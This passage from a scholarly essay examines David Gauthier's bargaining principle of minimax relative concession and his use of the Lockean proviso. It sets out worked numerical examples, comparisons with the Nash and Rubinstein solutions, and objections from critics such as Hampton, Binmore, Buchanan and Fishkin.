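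Someone who gets everything she claimed has a relative concession of 0, and someone who gains nothing has a relative concession of 1. Because relative concession is a ratio, the units of utility cancel out, so Gauthier can compare two people's concessions without comparing how pleased they are.

Minimax relative concession makes the largest of these concessions as small as possible. Fishkin's *Bargaining, Justice, and Justification* (1988) quotes a passage from the book in which each bargainer "advances his maximal claim and then offers a concession" no greater than this minimum.

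Suppose Ann and Ben must divide a sum of money and get nothing if they fail to agree. Ann's utility is her share, x. Ben's utility is the square root of his share, √(1 − x). Each could get a utility of at most 1, so Ann's relative concession is 1 − x and Ben's is 1 − √(1 − x). If one person's concession is larger, moving some money to that person reduces it, so the largest concession is smallest when the two are equal. That requires x = √(1 − x), or x² + x − 1 = 0, which gives x ≈ 0.618.

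In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a different solution, which maximizes the product of the two people's gains. Here the product is x√(1 − x), which is greatest when x = 2/3.

| Division | Ann's share | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Larger relative concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.707 | 0.500 (Ann) |
| Gauthier | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.382 (both) |
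| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.577 | 0.423 (Ben) |

Ben gets less than half the money under both rules because he is more cautious than Ann. He would be as happy with a quarter of the money for certain as with an even chance of all of it, whereas Ann would want half.

### Equal rationality

Gauthier argued that rational people would settle on his division by relying on a principle from the economist Frederik Zeuthen, that the next concession should come from whoever would lose less by conceding, in proportion to what they would lose from deadlock. He also assumed equal rationality, meaning that no rational bargainer can expect another to concede what she would not concede herself. If Ann proposes Nash's division, she asks Ben for a relative concession of 0.423 while offering only 0.333, and Ben refuses because he is as rational as she is.

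Uzan-Milofsky shows that much else depends on this assumption. It rules out bluffing, since fully informed people would not believe a threat that goes against the threatener's own interest. It supports Gauthier's claim that rational people are disposed to keep only fair agreements. His account of justice as a virtue that equally rational people would voluntarily accept also depends on it.

Harman objected that equally rational people may have unequal bargaining power, and that equal relative concessions follow only if everyone has the same attitude to conceding. Robert Goodin developed the point with examples. A collector who lacks one item may rationally pay far more for it than the seller could have expected. A poor person may accept a bad bargain because she cannot afford to hold out for a better one. Neither the collector nor the poor person is less rational than the person they bargain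 with. Gauthier could reply that his measure already takes account of people's tastes and circumstances, since these affect their utilities and what they would have without an agreement, but that does not explain why the person who can wait should settle for equal relative concessions.

Goodin concluded that the assumption covertly introduced impartiality into the premises. In *Rationality in Agreement* (1988), Harman had already called Gauthier's title potentially misleading, because Gauthier holds that certain principles of impartiality are prior to any actual agreement. In his 1988 reply to the symposium, Gauthier wrote that he would have to abandon "much of the core argument" of the book if equal rationality turned out to be "a concealed moral appeal" or inadmissible for some other reason.

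### Hampton's investors

Hampton also suspected a hidden appeal to morality, but she looked for it in the rule itself. In her example, Abel has $400 to invest and Mabel has $600. Alone they would earn 5 percent, or $20 and $30. A fund that accepts only deposits of at least $700 pays 10 percent, so together they would earn $100, which is $50 more than they would earn separately. If utility is proportional to money, Gauthier's rule splits the extra $50 equally, so Abel gets $45 and Mabel gets $55. Mabel might prefer to divide the interest in proportion to their investments, which would give her $60. Hampton also imagined her claiming two thirds of the extra $50 as the product of her contribution, which would bring her total to about $63.

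Copp suggested a defence of Gauthier's figures in which each investor first takes 10 percent on $400. Mabel's remaining $200 earns $20, of which she could have earned only $10 alone, so it seems fair to split the other $10. Hampton replied that Mabel's first $400 was as necessary to that extra return as Abel's $400, so it is unclear why only his should earn a further share. She thought each of these rules could sound fair, and that talk of a contract merely disguised a choice among intuitions about fairness.

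Gauthier answered in *Moral Artifice* (1988) that his rule rests on the analysis of rational bargaining, not on intuition, and that Abel and Mabel split the surplus equally because each has the same power to refuse. He also worked out what would happen if the two reinvested their interest. After two years Mabel would have over $700 and could earn 10 percent without Abel. From then on, the only surplus would be the additional interest on his money, and she would take half of it. After seven years she would have about $1,238 and he $710, compared with $1,169 and $779 if both had earned 10 percent throughout. The rule therefore need not favour the smaller investor in the long run, but Hampton could still ask why Mabel should collect half of the extra interest on Abel's savings.

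Hampton's other objection concerned rival coalitions. Suppose that Gable also has $400, and that he and Abel cannot invest together. Mabel can put $300 into a fund with each of them. Each partnership then deposits $700 and earns $70 in interest, $35 more than the partners would earn separately. Mabel gets half of that surplus plus the $15 she could have earned alone, or $32.50. The two partnerships together earn her $65, which is $10 more than she would get by investing everything with Abel. She can use this option to demand better terms from Abel. Hampton thought Gauthier had considered what people could get alone but not what they could get by joining a different group. Game theorists take account of both in defining the core, the set of agreements that no individual or group could improve on by leaving.

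Gauthier granted in 1988 that bargaining among several people raised a problem about which groups would form, and that each person's contribution was not always easy to identify, but he saw "no reason to doubt" that applying his rule in several stages would solve this. In a note he suggested that taking account of Mabel's power to disrupt an agreement might lead to something related to the Shapley value, which gives each person the average amount they would add to the group across all the orders in which its members could join. He did not work this out, which is a substantial omission because a social contract involves a great many people.

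### Large societies

Hardin (1988), in *Bargaining for Justice*, held that the success of Gauthier's theory of distributive justice depends on whether the rule is workable and compelling. He argued that the rule could not be applied to a real economy, because it leaves out the costs of cooperating and because hardly anyone in a large society can say how much of the surplus a particular person produced. Most people also cannot get better terms by threatening to withdraw, since the others would lose almost nothing if they left. Braybrooke had complained in 1987 that the bargainers would need more information than any government could collect. Uzan-Milofsky reports no specific reply from Gauthier to either of them.

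Gauthier did answer Buchanan's two objections in his 1988 reply. Buchanan pointed out that two firms could cooperate to exploit their customers, so cooperation need not be good for everyone. Gauthier replied that cooperation has value for those who take part, and that its harm to others "need not be worrying". After all, society does not benefit when the two prisoners in the original Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate. This reply is consistent with his account of bargaining, but it does not answer the earlier complaint about outsiders.

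Buchanan also doubted that people would keep cooperating as their numbers grew. Gauthier replied that ties of community develop naturally, and that a practice needs widespread but not universal compliance. He thought that if governments spent taxes wisely, people could expect to do better by paying voluntarily than by paying only under coercion. Uzan-Milofsky finds this unconvincing because in a large country one person's contribution makes little difference and few people will notice if it is missing. She is right that this weakens the incentive to pay, and agreement on how to divide the gains would not restore it.

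### What goes wrong with three people

In their chapter of the 1991 volume, Gaertner and Klemisch-Ahlert showed that the rule needed changing even on mathematical grounds. Minimizing the largest relative concession selects a single Pareto-optimal outcome when there are two people who can also agree to lotteries over outcomes, but it may not when there are three or more.

Suppose that Ann and Ben again divide a sum of money, but each now has a utility equal to their share. Cara must also join the agreement, and she can receive any utility from 0 to 1 without affecting the others. Splitting the money equally between Ann and Ben makes the largest relative concession as small as possible, at 0.5. The rule is then indifferent between giving Cara 0.5 and giving her 1, so it allows an outcome that is worse for her and better for nobody. A rule requiring everyone's concession to be equal would be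 worse still, because it would give Cara only 0.5.

A lexicographic rule solves this problem by minimizing the largest concession, then minimizing the next largest among the outcomes that remain, and so on. Under this rule, Cara gets 1. Since a person's relative gain is 1 minus their relative concession, the rule can also be stated as first maximizing the smallest relative gain. Imai had proposed a lexicographic solution in the 1980s. Driesen (2012), in *The Asymmetric Leximin Solution*, places it in a family of solutions that apply to every convex bargaining problem with any number of people and generally give Pareto-efficient results.

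In "Some Last Words" (p. 325), Gauthier accepted that this repaired the formal defect and that his rule needed "at least some modification". But he complained that the new version, like his own, ignored how people had produced what they were dividing. Cara might have earned her payoff herself, or Ann and Ben might have done the work for her. The rule treats both cases alike if the possible utilities are the same.

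This is a good criticism, but it applies to any rule that considers only utilities, including Nash's. It also gives some support to Hampton, who had asked how much of the interest was due to Mabel's money. Gauthier's answer to her, that an equal split reflects equal bargaining power, is incomplete if the history of production also matters.

### Nash, Binmore and Rubinstein

Game theorists had a more basic complaint, that Gauthier had never specified how the bargaining takes place. Nash had defended his own solution partly by listing properties that a solution should have and proving that only his has them all. The most disputed of these, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that removing options nobody would have chosen leave the result unchanged.

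Gauthier's rule violates this requirement. In the original example, Ben's utility is the square root of his share. If a new law prevented Ann from taking more than 80 percent of the money, Nash's division would still give her two thirds. Under Gauthier's rule, her share would fall from 0.618 to about 0.542 because her best possible payoff would fall from 1 to 0.8, even though neither rule would have given her more than 80 percent without the law. Gauthier thought that the most a person could have claimed should affect what she gets. This is a reasonable view about fairness, but it is harder to show that it would also affect what self-interested people agree to.

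Nash's other defence used a model of the negotiations. Ann and Ben each name a demand at the same time. If the demands are compatible, both get what they asked for; otherwise, neither gets anything. When they know exactly which demands are compatible, any efficient division in which both gain is an equilibrium. But if they are slightly unsure, each has to weigh the benefit of demanding a little more against the risk of getting nothing. Nash showed that the equilibrium then comes close to the division that maximizes the product of their gains.

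Binmore (1988), in *Gauthier and Nash*, argued that these two defences belong together, because nobody can judge which properties a solution should have without some idea of how people will negotiate. Gauthier had asked whether any principles of rational bargaining applied in every context, as he thought the principle of maximizing expected utility did. Binmore answered that none did. He classed Gauthier's rule as a version of one that the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published in 1975, and he described a game by Hervé Moulin that produces their solution. In Moulin's game the players bid probabilities, and the highest bidder proposes a deal. If the other player accepts, a referee holds a lottery that puts the deal into effect with the probability bid and otherwise leaves both players with no gain. Binmore asked who had organized this game, where the referee came from, and what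 made the players obey the rules, which are awkward questions for a contract that is supposed to come before any institutions.

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model assumes much less, and doesn't require that the two people have equal bargaining power or that either thinks the outcome fair. They take turns making offers, and both lose by delay. Suppose that they are dividing 1 unit, that each values it in proportion to their share, and that waiting one round reduces its value to a fraction d. If whoever makes the offer can expect to keep m, the other person will accept as little as dm, because waiting a round to make the next offer would be worth the same to them. So 1 − m = dm, and m = 1/(1 + d). If d is 0.9, the person who makes the first offer keeps about 0.526, and as the rounds get shorter both shares approach one half. With Ann and Ben's original utilities and equal patience, the result approaches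 Nash's division instead of Gauthier's.

Binmore thought Nash's solution had no merit as an ethical concept and served only to predict what self-interested people would do under certain ideal conditions. Gauthier wanted one rule to be both ethical and predictive, so he could not simply adopt Nash's and keep the rest of his theory.

### Gauthier's retreat and the later principle

Uzan-Milofsky reports that Gauthier came to see the force of the non-cooperative approach after hearing Rubinstein speak at a conference. In *Uniting Separate Persons* (1993), Gauthier wrote that it "simply undercut" what he had said about bargaining. He also gave up equal rationality, which he now called part of a "flawed argument". He still had doubts about the independence of irrelevant alternatives and about the rejection of Zeuthen's principle, but he no longer offered an independent defence of minimax relative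 concession. To defend it, he said, one would have to show that it gives the same result as Nash's solution in the circumstances of the social contract.

Both rules give Abel $45 and Mabel $55, because each values money in proportion to its amount. The rules give different results for Ann and Ben, because Ben is more cautious. So the defence Gauthier had in mind would depend on what people want and how they feel about risk, and he could no longer derive his rule from rationality alone.

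Gauthier later returned to the principle, calling it maximin proportionate gain. It selects the outcome that makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible, so it still gives Ann and Ben 0.618 each, but he now justified it differently. In "Twenty-Five On" (2013) and "Achieving Pareto-Optimality", two late essays collected in *Rational Deliberation*, he rejected the orthodox theory of rational choice in favour of one "based on Pareto-optimality and cooperation". Pareto-optimality alone cannot single out his principle, because every division of the money between Ann and Ben is Pareto-optimal if they leave none unclaimed. Gauthier therefore has to use the idea of cooperation to explain why proportionate gains matter, which is close to what Hampton had asked him to explain in 1988.

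Moehler (2016), in *Orthodox rational choice contractarianism*, agrees with Gauthier that orthodox theory cannot justify maximin proportionate gain, but he thinks Gauthier was wrong to give up the orthodox approach. Moehler confines that approach to societies whose members disagree so deeply about morality that they share only an overarching goal, and argues that it then justifies a rival principle. In a later article, he identifies the goal as lasting peaceful cooperation and sets two conditions on how people should resolve their conflicts. Each person should get a share that reflects their actual bargaining power, which he represents with Nash's solution, and each should get enough to live on if there is enough for everyone. Nash's solution would give Ben a third of the money, and Gauthier's would give him about 38 percent. If Ben needed 40 percent to survive and Ann could manage on the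 rest, only Moehler's principle would guarantee him enough.

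## What people may bring to the bargain

Gauthier's division rule measures each person's gain from what they would have without an agreement, so the division depends heavily on what counts as theirs at that point. Gauthier used the Lockean proviso to settle this. It "prohibits worsening the situation of others", except where someone must do so to avoid worsening their own position (quoted from the book in Lehning 1990, *Right Constraints?*).

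Under the proviso, whether Jones has worsened Smith's situation depends on how Smith would have fared in Jones's absence. If Jones pushes Smith into a river, Smith is worse off than he would have been without Jones, so the proviso forbids the push. If Smith falls in by himself and Jones walks past, Smith is no worse off than he would have been without Jones. Jones has failed to better Smith's situation but has not worsened it, so the proviso does not forbid walking past.

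Locke said that people could take unowned land and goods if they left "enough, and as good" for others, and Robert Nozick read this proviso as a ban on making others worse off. Gauthier extended it from acquiring things to conduct in general, with an exception for cases where someone has to lose and the only choice is who. Since others may not better themselves by interfering with what a person is using, the proviso gives each person a sphere of exclusive control, and so a basic set of rights, before any agreement.

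### Masters and slaves

Gauthier's main illustration is a society of masters and slaves. The masters have to pay for the force that keeps the slaves at work, so both sides could apparently gain if the slaves agreed to serve willingly and the masters dismissed the overseers.

Suppose a master and a slave together produce 22 units of goods, 4 of which go to overseers, and the master and slave could each produce 10 living alone. Both value goods in proportion to their amount, so Gauthier's rule divides any surplus equally.

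| | Master | Slave |
|---|---|---|
| Slavery, with overseers | 16 | 2 |
| Willing service, bargained from slavery | 18 | 4 |
| Living apart | 10 | 10 |
| Cooperation, bargained from living apart | 11 | 11 |

The former slave has promised to serve for 4 units, but once the overseers have gone he could have 10 by leaving, so he has no reason to stay. Gauthier concluded that bargainers must remove the gains from coercion before they begin, because the people who were coerced would not willingly keep an agreement built on those gains. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) therefore rejected Buchanan's baseline, which is whatever people would have if they interacted without cooperating. In this case, that baseline is slavery. He also rejected John Harsanyi's baseline, which is what each would get if both carried out their threats.

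Uzan-Milofsky calls this justification forward-looking. People have reason to observe the proviso before any contract exists because otherwise others would not accept them as partners, or would not keep to the terms afterwards.

But if the overseers are waiting in the next valley and will bring the former slave back, he gets 2 by leaving and 4 by staying, so it is rational for him to keep the bargain. Kraus and Coleman argued in 1987 that some unfair bargains are stable and that it can be rational to accept them, and Harman made a similar point in 1988. Gauthier can reply that someone who stays out of fear is not complying voluntarily, and that the master must keep paying to maintain the threat. This reply may achieve little, because even under outright slavery, after paying the full bill for overseers, the master has 16, while the proviso offers him 11.

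Gauthier also argued that coerced transfers are irrational because they produce nothing new. One person gives something up and gets no benefit in return, so nobody would make such a transfer willingly. Harman answered that such a transfer can secure peace, since a better-off person may benefit from paying a worse-off one not to attack.

Goodin asked why a purely rational egoist should care that coercion had shaped the starting point if the agreement still left him better off. He thought Gauthier's argument relied on moral offence. He said the same of the distinction between worsening someone's situation and failing to better it, which means nothing to an egoist. Uzan-Milofsky defends Gauthier on offence. She argues that he needs to show only that people resent unfair terms and break them, not that their resentment is rational. Anyone who wants their compliance should therefore remove the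 unfairness. This is a sensible defence, but it makes the proviso depend on how people happen to feel, and Gauthier had wanted to derive it from rational choice.

### From existing practices to an agreement before society

In part IV of "Why Contractarianism?", Gauthier argues, without mentioning the proviso, for a starting point free of existing institutions. He begins with the instability he expected to undo unfair practices. Anyone who could gain from renegotiating has an incentive to press for it, though not necessarily a sufficient one. Those who would lose will defend the status quo, but he thinks they will have little success persuading people who attend to their own advantage and see through ideology.

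Defenders of the status quo do not have to persuade anyone if they control the courts and the police. A new agreement could also be as unstable as the old practices, since some people would do better under yet another one. Gauthier answers this second difficulty by arguing that people keep most steadily to terms that favour everyone equally, because each person then thinks the terms good enough to accept and nobody thinks the others would have settled for less.

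Gauthier then considers the agreement that people would make now. Its terms would depend on their bargaining power, which existing institutions have shaped. For example, a tenant who renegotiates with his landlord does so under laws that already determine who owns the land. If those laws are arbitrary, so are the new terms. Arbitrariness, in a phrase that Svejda quotes, "must infect any agreement" that existing practices do much to shape. Gauthier concludes that rational people will instead consider what they would have agreed to before there were any social institutions.

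This is much harder to accept than the move from existing practices to present agreement. People who could gain by renegotiating now have a practical reason to demand it. The tenant has no such reason to demand the terms he would have obtained in a situation that never existed if he lacks the bargaining power to get them. He can complain that the terms he actually has are arbitrary, but Gauthier needs equal rationality to give that complaint any force. Gauthier argues that equally rational people expect equal gains, and that terms reflecting past inequality fail to express their equality. When he gave up equal rationality in 1993, he therefore damaged this argument as well as his rule of division.

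Gauthier concedes that understanding the argument does not make it rational for the victims of an unfair order to defy it, or give those whom the order favours a reason to give up their advantage. But people do gain a clearer view of their relations and can now recognize some of them as coercive. He compares this to Jürgen Habermas's ideal speech situation, a discussion without coercion or limits among free and equal people. In such a discussion the privileged would have no argument for their larger share and could keep it only by force. He grants that they might succeed, but adds that coercion is not agreement and has no stability of its own.

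Ronald Dworkin objected in 1975 that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement, so it cannot bind anyone as a promise does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual contractarian reply, that the contract is a thought experiment for discovering what practical rationality requires. This answers Dworkin but is in tension with Gauthier's concession. If it can be irrational to act on the result of the experiment, then the experiment gives people a standard for criticizing their practices but not yet a reason to change them. Gauthier kept the device anyway, and in "Twenty-Five On" he was still asking what terms people would accept if they could do the impossible and choose them together.

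Svejda doubts that the choice has anything to do with us. A person is somebody's daughter, colleague or friend, and these roles make sense only within practices that have their own constraints. Without these roles and practices, the chooser is a stranger, and we can't infer from a stranger's preferences what would serve ours. He allows that someone can imagine living in the fourteenth century, but she would still be imagining herself within practices, only different ones. Annette Baier had made a related complaint about the book, that Gauthier's bargainers seem to have forgotten their parents, nurses and tutors.

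Gauthier might reply that he wants to remove the effect of institutions on people's bargaining power, not on their characters. A landlord can ask what he would have settled for if he did not own the land and still be recognizably himself. Morris's objection is harder to answer. He argued that people who judge their institutions by preferences those institutions gave them can show only that the two are consistent. Uzan-Milofsky thinks this leaves Gauthier with a dilemma. Either his bargainers are real people whose preferences are biased by their society, or they choose from behind something like Rawls's veil of ignorance, and the theory is no longer about bargaining.

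### Buchanan on correcting the past

Buchanan objected to any correction of what people bring to the bargain, though not to investigating how they came to hold it. In 1988 he wrote that the slaves in Gauthier's example are in their position "only because of some inability to enforce more favourable terms". He argued that for a contractarian, fairness comes from agreement, so taking something from the masters without their agreement violates the only standard available. He asked whether earlier violations of fairness could justify new ones.

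He also doubted that anyone could work out how people would have fared on separate islands, and thought that even coerced people would probably do better in a group than alone. The second point is a problem for Gauthier's own illustration. If the slave could produce only 1 unit alone, not 10, then slavery, which gives him 2, would leave him better off than he would be in the master's absence, and the proviso as stated would not condemn it.

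Gauthier replied that "failure to rectify past injustice destabilises present arrangements". Uzan-Milofsky argues that this works only if the proviso corrects all such injustice, and she sides with Buchanan because it plainly does not. Her requirement is too strict, since removing some sources of resentment could make an agreement more stable even if others remained. But Gauthier does need to explain why his baseline removes the grievances that matter most for stability, since the slave who produces only 1 unit alone is likely to feel just as aggrieved as the one who produces 10.

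### Distress, dinner parties and permitted harms

Fishkin and Goodin both objected that the proviso does not rule out some kinds of coercion. For example, a driver who finds a stranded traveller in the desert and charges a ludicrous sum for a lift has not worsened the traveller's situation, because without the driver there would be no lift. An employer who pays very low wages to someone with no other way to live has not worsened that person's situation either.

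In *Bargaining, Justice, and Justification*, Fishkin added the example of a dinner party with three people. The host, A, leaves a guest, B, to choose between torture and whatever bargain the other guest, C, offers. C has not caused B's predicament, so C may extract money from B. Fishkin imagined A and C taking turns to hold such parties for each other, without either violating the proviso.

Gauthier agreed that C does not violate the proviso by bargaining with B. But A does violate it, since A worsens B's situation by forcing the choice on him, and if A and C have arranged to exchange these opportunities, both violate it. This answers the case in which A and C conspire, but not the one in which C merely happens to be there and takes the money, which repeats the case of the desert driver.

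Gauthier said that cases like the driver's disturb us because they breach an ordinary social practice of helping people in distress, and that they are not simple bargaining situations. Uzan-Milofsky thinks this reply misses the point, because Gauthier had set out to derive a morality, not to defend the customary one. Gauthier had a better answer available in "Why Contractarianism?", where people agree in advance to help whenever the burden is small and the benefit large. If the driver and the traveller both belong to a society with that practice, the driver wrongs the traveller by breaking the agreed terms, whatever the proviso permits. This answer would not protect a traveller from outside the society, and it is less clear that it would protect the worker, since decent wages may cost the employer a good deal.

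In their 1988 paper, Hubin and Lambeth looked at what the proviso allows people to do to one another. A farmer may ruin his neighbour's entire crop if that is the only way to save a little of his own, because the exception for avoiding a loss sets no limit on the harm done to others. People may use others in unpleasant ways so long as those used benefit overall. Someone may kill or steal if another person would have done it anyway, since the victim would have been no better off in the offender's absence.

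These cases follow from the wording of the rule, and Gauthier did not dispute them individually. In 1993 he said that the proviso was not meant to be "the last word on morality, but only the first". The later agreement could prohibit all three kinds of conduct, but what people have done to one another before the agreement also affects the terms they can get. The farmer who has saved his crop, and whose neighbour has none, begins the bargain with an advantage that the proviso has let him keep.

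### Jim's house

Danielson raised a problem about property in his 1988 review. Jim builds a house, which leaves homeless Bob no worse off than before. But when the two later bargain, Jim's ownership is already part of the starting point, and it may block a public housing scheme that would have been better for Bob. Danielson thought critics of private schools and private medicine often have a similar worry. He proposed that people bring only their personal rights to the bargain and settle property and public goods by agreement.

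Suppose Jim and Bob would each have 2 units alone, and a shared housing scheme would give them 12 to divide. If they bargain before Jim builds anything, the surplus is 8 and each ends up with 6. If Jim first builds a house that raises his own holding to 6, the surplus is only 4, so Jim ends up with 8 and Bob with 4.

Gauthier accepted in *Moral Artifice* (1988) that the proviso could have this effect, and that some people would end up worse off than if everything except personal rights had been open to agreement. But he insisted they would still be better off than with no interaction, as Bob is with 4 units instead of 2. He also argued that leaving property out of the starting point would make the eventual agreement less stable.

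Unlike the slave, Bob does have a reason to keep his agreement, which helps Gauthier. The slave who agreed to serve for 4 could get 10 by walking away, whereas Bob would get only 2. Yet Gauthier also relied on people's resentment of unfair terms, and Bob may well resent having lost 2 units because Jim started building first.

In 1993 Gauthier restated the rule on property. People may have exclusive use of a resource only so far as this benefits them "without net cost" to those who could previously use it in common. Uzan-Milofsky asks whether the net cost includes what Bob loses in the later bargain, which Gauthier did not specify. Danielson has won the argument if it does, and his objection still stands if it doesn't.

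### The proviso as a moral premise

Gauthier returned to the proviso briefly in "Some Last Words" (p. 325), without answering these critics one at a time. He called the book's version "at best only a first approximation". He thought a better formulation would still leave the strongest challenges unanswered, because they concern whether the proviso is relevant to agreement and compliance at all. He admitted he was occasionally tempted to "discharge the proviso from its contractarian employment", but each time he returned to the view that a full contractarian theory needs the proviso to turn a Hobbesian state of nature, in which people may do anything to one another, into a Lockean one, in which they already have rights.

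Gauthier conceded more in *Uniting Separate Persons* (1993), writing, "I agree that the proviso is a moral premise." He said the remaining question was whether it is rational to accept it as a constraint on the bargain. The concession is a large change for a theory that was supposed to derive morality from non-moral premises, but it would do the theory little harm if everyone had sufficient reason to accept the proviso before bargaining.

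But not everyone seems to have such a reason. The slave does, and so does anyone who expects others to refuse to deal with people who violate the proviso. The master with 16 units does not, unless the slaves can make him lose more from their service than he gains. Buchanan's baseline requires nothing of the master that he would not do anyway, but it lets him bring the proceeds of slavery into the contract. Gauthier's baseline excludes those proceeds, and to justify this Gauthier would have to show the master why it is rational to settle for 11 units.
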